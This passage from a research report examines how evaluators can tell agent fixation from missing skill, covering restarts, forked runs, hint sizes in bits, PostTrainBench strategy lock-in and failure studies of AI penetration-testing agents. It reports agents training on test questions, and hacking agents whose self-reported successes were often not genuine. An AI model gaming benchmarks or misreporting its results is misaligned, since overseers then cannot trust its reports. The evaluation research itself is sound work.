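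AgentRx sometimes identifies a symptom as the cause of a failure. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and made plans that relied on it, but AgentRx identified the cause as a content filter that blocked the agent much later. The original run alone doesn't show whether the agent could have recovered after a given step. An evaluator can test this by continuing copies of the run from just before and just after that step and comparing how often they succeed.

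### Trying each step in isolation

The evaluator lists the steps of a known solution and gives the model each one separately, with everything it needs to complete that step. If the model keeps failing a necessary step, it probably lacks a skill, and the evaluator can stop there. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failed question may reflect random variation in the output, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer. The evaluator therefore needs several versions of each step and several attempts at each version.

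*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a more formal version for models that work with images as well as text. The test scores a step with the correct results of the earlier steps supplied, with nothing supplied, and with false results supplied. For the library program, the evaluator would ask for a repair after naming the clock change as the cause, after naming no cause, and after wrongly naming the rounding function. If the model succeeds when given the correct cause, it can write the repair. If it does much worse when given the false cause than when given none, a wrong premise easily misleads it, as in narrative lock-in.

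An agent that passes every step in isolation may still fail the full task because it lacks skill, not because it is fixated. Small error rates add up, so a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Steps can also become harder inside a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than from the request for more answers.

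The questions can also give away the idea the agent missed. Asking how to add fourteen calendar days across a clock change reveals that the clock change matters, which the library agent never recognised. A fairer test adds an open question, such as what could make a due date one day early only in late October. The model may also have memorised the solution to a published exercise, so the evaluator should change details that affect the answer.

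### Restarting with the same total budget

A restart requires no knowledge of the solution. The usual way to measure its value is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. An evaluator who has made n runs, of which c succeeded, can estimate it as:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 20 runs, 6,188 of the 15,504 ways to choose five runs contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 60%. A simpler method is to treat 3 in 20 as the true success rate, which gives 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. Wei and colleagues used the full formula, with twelve runs per task.

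The formula can't estimate pass@k for more runs than the evaluator made, and it gives zero whenever no run succeeded. Zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, 50 runs would almost certainly include a success.

A high pass@k does not by itself point to fixation, because more runs also mean a larger total budget. A simple model shows why the evaluator should keep the total the same. Suppose a run picks a productive route with probability q and then succeeds at a constant rate λ, which means that its chance of succeeding in the next moment never changes. If it picks any other route, it never succeeds. The chance that a run with budget T succeeds is:

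P(T) = q × (1 − e^(−λT))

Suppose two agents have the same normal budget, B. The fixation-prone agent has q = 0.2 and λB = 5, so it rarely picks the productive route but finishes quickly when it does. The slow agent has q = 1 and λB = 0.22, so it always picks the productive route but usually runs out of time. This slowness is closer to a weak skill. If the evaluator splits the budget into five runs of B/5, each of the fixation-prone agent's runs succeeds with probability 0.2 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 0.126. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.126)⁵, or about 49%.

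| Runs | Fixation-prone agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run of B | 20% | 20% |
| Five runs of B | 67% | 67% |
| One run of 5B | 20% | 67% |
| Five runs of B/5 | 49% | 20% |

To tell a slow agent from a fixation-prone one, an evaluator has to hold the total budget fixed and vary how many runs share it. Given a budget of 5B, the slow agent does equally well with one long run or five shorter ones, but the fixation-prone agent gains nothing from extra time within a run. The evaluator can't see this difference from a single run, or from five full-length runs, which is the usual way to measure pass@5.

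Real agents also have to read the files and learn how the task works at the start of each new run. If this takes a tenth of B in each run, five short runs of the fixation-prone agent succeed about 34% of the time instead of 49%. The slow agent's success rate drops to about 10%, compared with 18% for one full run. The fixation-prone agent would then do best with three or four runs, and with ten it would use up the whole budget getting started. An evaluator who makes the runs too short could therefore miss fixation.

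Detecting even a large effect takes many runs. To tell a 49% success rate from a 20% one reliably, an evaluator needs about forty full-length runs and forty sets of five short ones. (This assumes a conventional 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

Old transcripts may make some of these runs unnecessary. In the model, 64% of the fixation-prone agent's successes in full-length runs come in the first fifth of the budget, compared with 22% of the slow agent's. The evaluator has to check the timing of successes separately for each task, because a mixture of easy and impossible tasks also produces early successes, and restarts don't help with the impossible ones. An agent that knows it has a short budget may also behave differently from one at the start of a long run.

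More runs also give the agent more chances to guess. If each run has a 2% chance of guessing the answer, the chance of at least one correct guess in fifty runs is about 64%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates lucky guesses from stable ability by counting a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a set threshold. That is sensible for measuring skill but too strict for measuring danger, because an attack that succeeds by luck still gives the attacker access.

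Restarts that don't help do not rule out fixation, since training may lead the model to the same wrong approach almost every time.

### When is it worth starting again?

The fixation-prone agent starts with a 20% chance of being on a productive route, and that chance falls the longer it runs without success. If it hasn't succeeded after a fifth of its budget, the chance is about 8%, while a new run would start at 20% again. The slow agent is always on the productive route, so restarting doesn't help it.

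Computer scientists faced the same choice with programs whose running time depends on chance. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart after a fixed time. If it is unknown, they recommended many short runs and a few long ones, with time limits that follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. The average total time is then longer than the best possible by at most a factor that grows logarithmically. This method doesn't require judging whether a run is stuck, but it does require recognising a success and being able to restart from the same state.

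In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) uses a similar idea to explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. The rate λ above describes how quickly a run succeeds at one task, while Ord models how quickly agents fail as tasks get longer, measured by the time a human would need. In this **constant-hazard model**, each extra minute of human work adds the same risk of failure. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many smaller ones, all of which the agent has to get right.

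If that were the whole explanation, agents would fail through separate slips rather than getting stuck on one idea. But Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a new analysis of the same kind of data. The analysis fitted a curve with a parameter that equals 1 if the risk per minute is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. The parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

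The data can't establish why the risk falls. Agents that get past the early choices may usually be on a good route, as in the model with q and λ. But Zhao proves that the same curve can arise if every task has a constant risk and some tasks are harder than others, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if its chance on every task is 50%, but 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Failures in that data therefore tended to recur on the same tasks, which limits how many of them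 plain restarts could recover. The cause could be a missing skill, a missing resource or a trained preference for the wrong approach.

### Forking the failed run

Restarts change everything about a run at once. To find out what was holding the agent back, an evaluator can fork the failed run and continue the copies in different ways:

- continue as before, with a neutral message such as "please carry on"
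- tell the agent to reconsider its approach, without suggesting another
- tell the agent which approach to take
- start a new run with the old run's notes
- start a new run without them

Each version should have the same remaining budget. The evaluator has to copy the conversation, the files, and the state of any other computers involved. The new runs should begin with the original files, because half-finished edits to the rounding function could cause separate problems.

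| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Continuing as before works as often as anything else | Bad luck or too little budget |
| Telling the agent to reconsider is enough | Fixation |
| Only naming the approach is enough | The agent could carry out the approach but did not choose it or think of it |
| A new run works without the notes but not with them | A false conclusion in the notes |
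| Nothing works | Missing skill or missing resources |

If the agent recovers only when the evaluator names the approach, fresh runs can help interpret the result. An agent that sometimes thinks of the approach in fresh runs but never in copies of the stuck run is probably fixated. If it never thinks of the approach in either, it may lack the knowledge, or training may have made it prefer something else every time.

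The evaluator needs several new continuations of the old run, not just its original ending. If they picked the run because it failed, the original ending is always a failure, so any other version will look good beside it. The evaluator should also choose the fork points in advance, for example after each quarter of the budget, because someone who chooses them afterwards may pick the moment just before the run stalled. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three versions in AI research tasks, but chose the fork points afterwards and used the original endings for comparison.

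In a control version of the test, the evaluator names an approach that cannot work. If this helps as much as naming the right one, the interruption itself probably caused the improvement.

All the versions start from the same failed run, so the evaluator can subtract one version's result from another's for each run and average the differences. To check whether chance could explain that average, a computer randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the new average is as large as the real one. Zhao used this method to compare the same calculations in short and long chains.

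### Measuring hints in bits

Hints range from a request to reconsider to the complete solution, so an evaluator needs a way to measure how much each one gave away. One measure is how much the hint raises the chance that the agent takes the right approach:

bits of help = log₂(chance after the hint ÷ chance before it)

A hint is worth one bit if it doubles the agent's chance of taking the right approach. Suppose the agent looks at the dates in only one in fifty copies of the stuck library run. Telling it that rounding is not the cause raises the chance to one in five, so that hint is worth log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.02), or 3.3 bits. Then telling it to look at the dates makes the right approach certain, which adds another 2.3 bits, for a total of about 5.6.

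In fresh runs, the same model starts with the dates three times out of ten, so telling it to look there gives it only 1.7 bits of information. The difference of 3.9 bits measures how much harder the old run has made it for the agent to reach the right idea. If the difference were close to zero, a restart would not have made the agent more likely to find the idea, and the old run would not be the cause of the failure.

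In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured expert help in bits of information when evaluating dangerous capabilities. In one of their methods, the model proposed several actions and an expert chose the best. Choosing one of eight equally likely actions provides three bits, so doing this at each of ten steps provides thirty.

Measuring hints in bits also allows a rough comparison with restarts. If the agent finds the right approach in one fresh run out of 2ᵇ, a b-bit hint replaces about 2ᵇ restarts on average. An attacker would need three or four runs to replace a 1.7-bit hint, about a thousand to replace a 10-bit hint, and about a billion to replace a 30-bit hint. Success with a 30-bit hint is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could succeed by restarting.

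When the agent never finds the approach alone, the evaluator can set only a lower limit on the size of the hint. If the agent didn't find the approach in any of 100 runs, its true chance of finding it alone is probably below 3%, so the hint is worth at least 5 bits and possibly far more.

The number of bits also doesn't show what kind of help the agent received. A random six-digit code is worth about 20 bits to an agent that must guess it, but entering it takes no skill. A hint worth only a few bits might explain a technique that the model had only partly learned. To check whether a hint supplies missing skill, the evaluator can try it on a model known to lack that skill, much as the chess experiments used their weakest players.

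### Changing the scaffold

An agent that fails all of these tests may still have the skill. If the scaffold shows only the first twenty lines of the test output, a fresh run has the same problem as the old one, and even the right hint may not be enough. The evaluator can change the scaffold while keeping the model, the task and the budget the same. This test usually takes the most work because someone has to build the new scaffold and check that it works. Easy repairs, such as showing the whole output, are worth trying first.

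Success with a new scaffold usually suggests that the agent lacked resources, but some scaffolds also affect fixation. A scaffold that regularly deletes old messages gives the agent something like a restart. One that requires the agent to list three possible causes before editing anything works like a standing instruction to consider alternatives. If the evaluator changes the tools, memory and instructions together, they can't tell which change helped. Changing one at a time avoids this problem but misses cases where the agent needs two changes at once.

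A specially built scaffold may also contain part of the solution. If its designer added a calendar arithmetic tool with the clock-change problem in mind, the agent's success is little evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar fault. The designer should therefore build the scaffold using practice tasks and see the test tasks only after finishing it.

### Is changing course itself a skill?

One objection to all of these tests is that knowing when to change course is itself a skill. On this view, a library agent that succeeds only after someone tells it to reconsider could not do the whole job alone, and the tests only show which skill it lacks.

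Psychologists have long faced a similar problem when they compare minds, and one way they address it is to remove an obstacle that might be hiding an ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know (competence) and what they do (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, as if surprised. They probably know that unsupported objects fall, and drop things because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, which could be due to the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which confirmed that his limit wasn't just in producing speech.

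The tests for fixation use the same method and treat the old conversation or the first idea as the obstacle. But poor control of the hands is clearly separate from knowledge of gravity, while a long task requires the ability to drop a bad idea. The distinction therefore supports saying that the library agent can do date arithmetic, but not that it can repair unfamiliar programs on its own. Firestone also notes that researchers still debate the distinction's theoretical status.

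The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For the library agent, the answer depends on which capability the evaluator means. The model reliably succeeds when it tries to add days across a clock change, so it has that capability, but it usually fails when it tries to repair the program, so it lacks that larger capability in that scaffold. A critic who calls switching a skill and an evaluator who reports fixation may therefore agree on all the facts but be talking about different capabilities.

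Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. A model that cannot write malicious software alone might still help an inexperienced programmer write some. So if a model lacks the skill of changing course, its user may be able to make up for that, for example by restarting the agent every forty actions.

An evaluator can answer the objection by defining fixation relative to a stated set of interventions. The evaluator would then report that the agent kept pursuing a failing approach and succeeded after being restarted or asked to reconsider, instead of reporting that it was fixated. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by adjusting a model's internal activity, from absent ones, which require training.

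This makes the claim testable, but an evaluator can choose hints that guarantee the result. If the hints include the full solution, almost every persistent failure counts as fixation, and if no hints are allowed, none does. The evaluator should therefore choose the hints before the tests, exclude any that would also let a model without the skill succeed, and report how many bits of information the rest provide.

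Success after an intervention isn't enough to show that the original failure was fixation. A run that fails because of one typing mistake will often succeed after a restart, though the agent was never stuck. The evaluator also needs evidence from the transcript that the agent persisted with an approach after repeated signs of failure. It can be difficult to judge what counts as the same approach, because two changes to a rounding function might be minor variations or tests of different ideas.

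For offensive capability, the set should contain only interventions an attacker could make. An attacker can improve the scaffold or give the agent general advice to reconsider, but may not be able to restart if the target is a live system, and usually can't name the right approach. The same failed run can therefore count as fixation for an evaluator who has the solution and as a missing skill for an attacker who does not.

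## Does a stuck agent succeed once someone else decides to switch?

The most direct test of this on long tasks comes from agents that train language models. Lim and colleagues forked three such runs and told the agent to switch to a method they named. The agent then scored higher than in the original run on all three tasks. Asking the agent to reconsider without naming a method did not help. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent could carry out another strategy and lacked only the decision to try one. They have good evidence for the first claim, but the second goes too far.

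The runs come from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. Its score is the trained model's score on the test. If a judge model detects that the agent trained the model on the test questions or submitted a different model, the run gets the base model's score.

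In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained. Agents have improved quickly since then. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 53.7% and the official model at 61.2% on a newer version of the benchmark with a single base model.

The task suits a study of fixation because agents can test their model after every experiment, so they have evidence when a method stops working.

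### Strategy and execution

Lim and colleagues separate the strategy of a training experiment from its execution. The strategy is the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. Execution is everything else, such as formatting the data, setting the learning rate and fixing bugs.

The two most important algorithms here are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers.

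For an agent that never changes strategy, Lim and colleagues divide the gap between its score and the best possible score into two parts:

V* − V(τ) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(τ)]

V* is the best score any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) is the best score the agent's first strategy could reach, and V(τ) is the best score in the agent's run. The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best possible score is 80, the agent's first strategy is fine-tuning, which could reach 60 at most, and the agent's best score is 50. The strategy gap is then 20 points, which only a change of strategy could recover, and the execution gap is 10 points, which better settings could recover.

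In practice nobody knows V* or V*(s₁), because finding them would mean trying every strategy with every setting. So when a score stops rising, it is unclear whether the strategy has reached its limit or the agent is executing it badly.

### How rarely agents change strategy

Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, of which 900 got as far as training a model. Of the 3,557 transitions from one training experiment to the next, only 74 (2.1%) changed the strategy. The agents changed the data source 38 times, the algorithm 35 times and the training stages once. They changed the algorithm in only 16 runs. Lim and colleagues call this **strategy lock-in**.

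The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because they could identify the data source in only 1,801 of 4,344 fine-tuning experiments. If agents changed data sources equally often in the rest, the overall rate would be nearer 4%, which is still low. Rank and colleagues found the same habit in the agents' files, which often held several numbered versions of a training script, sometimes up to version ten. Almost all of these scripts were for supervised fine-tuning.

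Which strategy an agent tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. In runs where Lim and colleagues could identify the first strategy, Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold began by fine-tuning all of the model's parameters 72% of the time, while OpenAI's Codex CLI began by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters 90% of the time. The difference went in the same direction for all 28 combinations of test and base model. But both methods are supervised fine-tuning, so the agents' defaults were less different than these figures suggest.

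A low rate of switching isn't always a fault. Claude Code never changed strategy on BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, but the models it trained averaged 86% there, so it had little reason to. The low rates on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, are more worrying because scores stayed close to zero. Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6% of transitions there, and Codex CLI in 2.5%.

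Switching did not always help either. A model's win rate on a writing test rose from about 8% to 16.7% after one change of algorithm, but in another run, the score on a substitute for that test fell from 0.539 to 0.478 after a similar change.

### More experience and more computation

Lim and colleagues then tested three explanations for lock-in. They had Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, train one base model, Qwen3-1.7B, for AIME 2025, GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

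Because the agent might lack experience, the researchers gave it a journal for recording results, a library of advice condensed from 908 documents about training, and a second agent that evaluated its models and suggested improvements. The agent reached 75.1% with this help and 48.6% without it, on a scale where 0% is the base model's average and 100% is the official model's. The HumanEval score rose from 32.0% to 62.8%.

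The extra help improved execution but not the choice of strategy. In one run per test, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote scripts for it but never ran them, and trained 14 fine-tuned versions instead. On AIME, the agent used only reinforcement learning and ignored three suggestions to fine-tune first. In both tests it stayed with the method it had started, so a preference for fine-tuning alone doesn't explain its choices.

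The contrast between 22 and 0 is weaker than it looks, because Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion every time the evaluator made it, and an ignored suggestion is likely to be repeated. Two ideas account for 14 of the 21 refusals.

With help, the agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as it did alone, so it might also have needed the extra computation to find a better strategy. Lim and colleagues conclude that more computation refines a strategy without changing it. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token use, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem.

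This evidence is weaker than the experience test because it comes from tracking token use within runs, not from varying the budget. Rank and colleagues varied reasoning effort directly, with mixed results. Raising effort from medium to high lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score from 19.7% to 17.2% but raised GPT-5.3 Codex's from 13.8% to 17.8%.

### Telling the agent to switch

The remaining explanation is that the agent doesn't decide to switch, so Lim and colleagues had people make that decision. They first tried this before training began. For AIME, the agent proposed fine-tuning, and a reviewer asked it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent checked the base model, found it could already produce answers in the right format, and sensibly skipped fine-tuning. But its score peaked early, and it then kept adjusting the same settings, even repeating attempts listed as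 failures in its journal. The agent still got stuck after the review, only on a different strategy.

Stepping in during the run worked better. Lim and colleagues took one completed run per test, all of which had used fine-tuning, and forked each partway through. They told one copy to switch to reinforcement learning (for HumanEval, after a round of fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions) and asked another to reconsider its strategy. Both copies had as much time left as the original run had at that point.

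| Test | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% (on 150 problems) | 65.2% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Switching raised scores by 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The AIME differences are too small to mean much. All three agents asked to reconsider decided to keep fine-tuning.

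These forks are good evidence that the agent could carry out reinforcement learning. The instruction named the method, but the agent wrote the code, prepared the data and ran the training itself. A lack of technical skill therefore doesn't explain why it didn't use the method in the original runs.

### Was only the decision missing?

Telling an agent to use reinforcement learning also tells it which strategy is promising. Lim and colleagues chose this method after the original runs had ended, and it is a natural choice for tasks where a program can check the answers. They did not test an instruction that named a poor method, so the forks can't show how much of the gain came from knowing which strategy to try.

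Rank and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the hint's size. Opus 4.6 used reinforcement learning in 3% of their tasks, all on AIME or GSM8K. These are two of the benchmark's seven tests, so the rate on them was about one in ten. Naming the method would then give the agent about 3.3 bits of information, equivalent to ten restarts. The real figure may be quite different, because the agents in that study worked without the journal, library and evaluator.

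In one HumanEval run, the evaluator had recommended reinforcement learning eleven times and the agent never tried it, so knowing about the alternative wasn't enough. This supports the idea that the decision to switch was missing, since an agent can ignore a suggestion but is expected to follow an instruction. But the agent may have rejected the suggestion because it expected reinforcement learning to take too long or to fail. In that case it lacked good judgement about training methods, which is closer to a missing skill.

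A bigger problem is that the original runs were unusually poor. The GSM8K run ended at 47.8%, while three other runs with the same scaffold averaged 77.3%. Even after the switch, the agent scored 12 points below that average. On HumanEval, the switch raised the score to 62.8%, exactly the average of three ordinary runs. In one HumanEval run, fine-tuning alone levelled off at 102 or 103 of 164 problems, which is also between 62% and 63%. Some of the gain that Lim and colleagues credit to a better strategy may therefore have made up for poor execution in the original run.

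The study did not include a fresh run with the same remaining time, which would have been a useful comparison because a restart might have led to the better method without anyone choosing it. On AIME, the same agent with the same scaffold used fine-tuning in the run that Lim and colleagues forked, but only reinforcement learning in another. If the first choice varies like this, some of the lock-in is fixation that a restart could undo.

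The results also may not apply to newer agents. The forks cover three runs of one agent with one base model. Lim and colleagues left out Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 because their results varied widely or because they contaminated the training data, for example by training on test questions. Those are good reasons to leave them out of a controlled comparison, but it is unknown whether these models lock in as often.

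### Building the switch into the scaffold

The instruction to switch can come from another AI agent instead of a person. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold in which worker agents run experiments, reviewers compare the results, and a main agent that runs no experiments decides what to try next. It averaged 54.5% on PostTrainBench with the base model Qwen3-4B, compared with 46.5% for the best of the other scaffolds they tested with the same agent model.

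Without the reviewers, the score fell to 44.7%. In eleven cases a reviewer's report changed the main agent's next action, and six of these concerned research ideas or how to divide the work. Reviews had more influence here than in Lim and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the main agent's context isn't full of its own attempts to make one strategy work. But reviewers also catch false reports of progress, so the drop in score doesn't measure the value of switching alone. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the other agents were locked in.

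*TrainExplorer* (2026) tests a scaffold designed to overcome lock-in. Before training begins, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 papers and lists candidate strategies for the task. Other agents then propose an experiment, run it and analyse the result. They change only one component of the training process at a time, so that any change in the score can be traced to that component.

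With GLM-5.2 as the agent model, this scaffold scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code. The scaffold changed the training objective or data source in 37.5% of transitions, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, so agents can change strategy much more often without a person telling them to.

It's less clear that the extra switching raised the score. By the benchmark's weights, about 3.3 of the 7.3 points gained come from BFCL, where Claude Code scored 94% with one base model but only 31% to 35% with the other three. Averages near a third would result if one run in three succeeded and the others failed or were disqualified, which would have little to do with strategy.

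In tests with one base model, the scaffold also scored 5.3 points lower without the planning stage and 3.6 points lower when agents could change several components at once. *TrainExplorer* gives no switch rates for these versions, so it can't show whether they did worse because they switched less.

These results support Lim and colleagues' finding that agents explore too few strategies, but not their conclusion that agents lack only the decision to switch. The planning stage makes the agents consider alternatives, but it also shows them which methods have worked for other researchers. A better test would give one group of agents the library and require another group to change strategy when their scores stop rising.

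Models may also be able to learn how to choose a strategy. Zheng and colleagues trained GLM-5.3 on records of 350 successful post-training runs, which raised its PostTrainBench score with Qwen3-4B from 36.6% to 45.6%. The score rose to 48.2% when they kept the full records but did not train the model to imitate decisions that GLM-5.3 itself had rated as poor. Some of this gain probably came from better execution, and the training material overlapped with HumanEval. Still, the additional improvement from not imitating poor decisions suggests that part of what looks like fixation in these agents is a lack of research judgement, which a restart would not fix.

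## What do the transcripts of failed hacking runs show?

Agents that fail at hacking tasks often repeat actions that have already failed, but they usually have other problems too. They lack tools, misread results, forget what they found, or wrongly believe they have succeeded. Someone reading a transcript can see which of these faults occurred, but can seldom tell which one made the run fail or whether the agent could have done anything else.

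### An early count

PentestGPT, a 2023 scaffold for penetration testing, appears in much of the research on this question. In its original form, the model proposes each command and a person runs it. Before building it, its developers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the same way on thirteen practice machines. They counted the main reasons for failure in 195 attempts.

| Reason for failure | Count |
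|---|---|
| Lost track of earlier results | 74 |
| Produced an invalid command | 55 |
| Reached a deadlock | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 40 |
| Misread source code | 37 |
| Could not build a working attack | 34 |

The counts add up to 285, so some attempts failed for more than one reason. The developers also noticed that the models pursued the most recent task in depth and seldom turned to other parts of the target. This resembles fixation, but poor memory may explain it. The models of the time could read far less text at once than current ones, and an agent that has lost its notes on the other services no longer knows to return to them.

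The models probably learned one habit in training, so restarting a run would not remove it. In 235 instances, they suggested guessing passwords by brute force, typically for any service with a login, although this was not part of the solution. The developers suspected that the models had learned this from reports of real break-ins.

### Missing tools and poor planning

Deng and colleagues took their 200 failed runs from five scaffolds, 40 from each. Two researchers sorted the failures by open coding, developing the categories as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They counted each failure once. They settled disagreements by discussion and do not report how often they disagreed.

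| Category | Share of failures | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% | Missing resources |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Missing resources or missing skill |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% | Missing resources (memory) |
| Committed too early to one line of attack | 16% | Fixation |
| Kept gathering information without acting | 12% | Under-commitment |
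| Completed separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% | Unclear |

Deng and colleagues call the first two categories "capability gaps" (42%) and the other four "complexity barriers" (58%). A run counts as a capability gap if the agent described the right attack but failed to carry it out, for example because it had no documentation for a tool. Despite the name, most of these failures look like the result of missing resources, not a limit of the model. To test this, the researchers gave PentestGPT the missing documentation and usage instructions. It then completed 38% of 104 web-security exercises, up from 27%, so the model already had the skill for the additional exercises.

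However, this test confirms only part of the diagnosis. The 11-point gain recovered about 15% of PentestGPT's failures on these exercises, while Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of all failures there to capability gaps that better tooling would fix. We should expect some difference, since a manual can't replace a tool that isn't installed.

The failures classed as complexity barriers are also a mixture. A run counts as one if the agent had used its tools successfully earlier, but the agent could still have lacked a skill it needed later. Even a case that looks like premature commitment can be ambiguous. In one case study, PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them without considering another way past the login. The researchers' redesigned scaffold got past the login, but only after looking up documentation on the alternative, so PentestGPT may not have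 known about it.

The share of each type of failure changed with the length of the task. Capability gaps made up 68% of failures on the web exercises, which usually take one to three steps. Complexity barriers made up 79% on a simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several computers. Planning probably matters more in longer attacks, but the rule for classifying failures may exaggerate the change. A failure counts as a complexity barrier only if the agent used its tools successfully earlier in the run, and a longer run gives it more chances to do so.

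### More than four causes per run

Yu and colleagues told each agent which security flaw to use, so it didn't have to work that out itself. They set up 20 practice targets with publicly known flaws and tested PentestGPT and two autonomous scaffolds, PentestAgent and EnIGMA. Each scaffold attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1.

Only 69 of the 132 successes that the agents reported were genuine. In the other 63 runs, the agents had accepted weak evidence, guessed the answer, or obtained it in a way unrelated to the flaw. The success rate based on their own reports was therefore nearly twice the real one.

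To explain the 291 failures, two authors read the same 60 transcripts and agreed on nine causes. They then labelled all the failed runs independently, and a third expert helped settle disputes by majority vote. On the full set, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 means two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. The labels are therefore reasonably consistent, but readers of the same transcript sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong.

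| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Failed to construct a working procedure | 80.8% |
| Repeated an action or idea that had already failed in the run | 66.7% |
| Assumed that unavailable commands, files or libraries were available | 56.4% |
| Drifted away from the relevant line of attack | 56.0% |
| Misjudged whether the attack had succeeded | 49.8% |
| Applied the flaw to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% |
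| Used a suitable tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
| Repeated a dead end from an earlier run | 35.7% |
| Got partway but failed to obtain the required proof | 7.9% |

The shares add up to 436%, so the average failed run had more than four of these problems. At least 47% of the runs must have had both of the top two, and either problem could have led to the other. A run would get both labels whether the agent lacked the skill to build a working attack and repeated itself because it had nothing better to try, or fixated on one broken version and never got round to building one that it could have made work.

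Yu and colleagues describe a particularly strong link between drifting and repetition. They report that agents repeated failed actions in 75% of the runs that drifted, but also in 56% of those that did not.

The dead ends that recurred across runs are more informative about restarts. The runs were independent, so an agent in its second attempt could not know what had failed in the first. If it chose the same dead end, the model's training or the way the task was presented probably led it there, and another restart might well do the same. The rate of repetition among second and third attempts is probably above 35.7%, because that figure includes first attempts, which have no earlier run to repeat.

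### A stronger model can repeat itself more

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 changed how often agents repeated failed actions, but not always in the same direction.

| Scaffold | Failed runs with repetition, GPT-4.1 | Failed runs with repetition, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 29 of 56 (52%) | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| PentestAgent | 41 of 54 (76%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| EnIGMA | 40 of 47 (85%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

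A stronger model solves the easier tasks, so its remaining failures come from harder ones, where repetition may be more common. This can't fully explain the PentestGPT result, because both the number and the share of runs with repetition rose.

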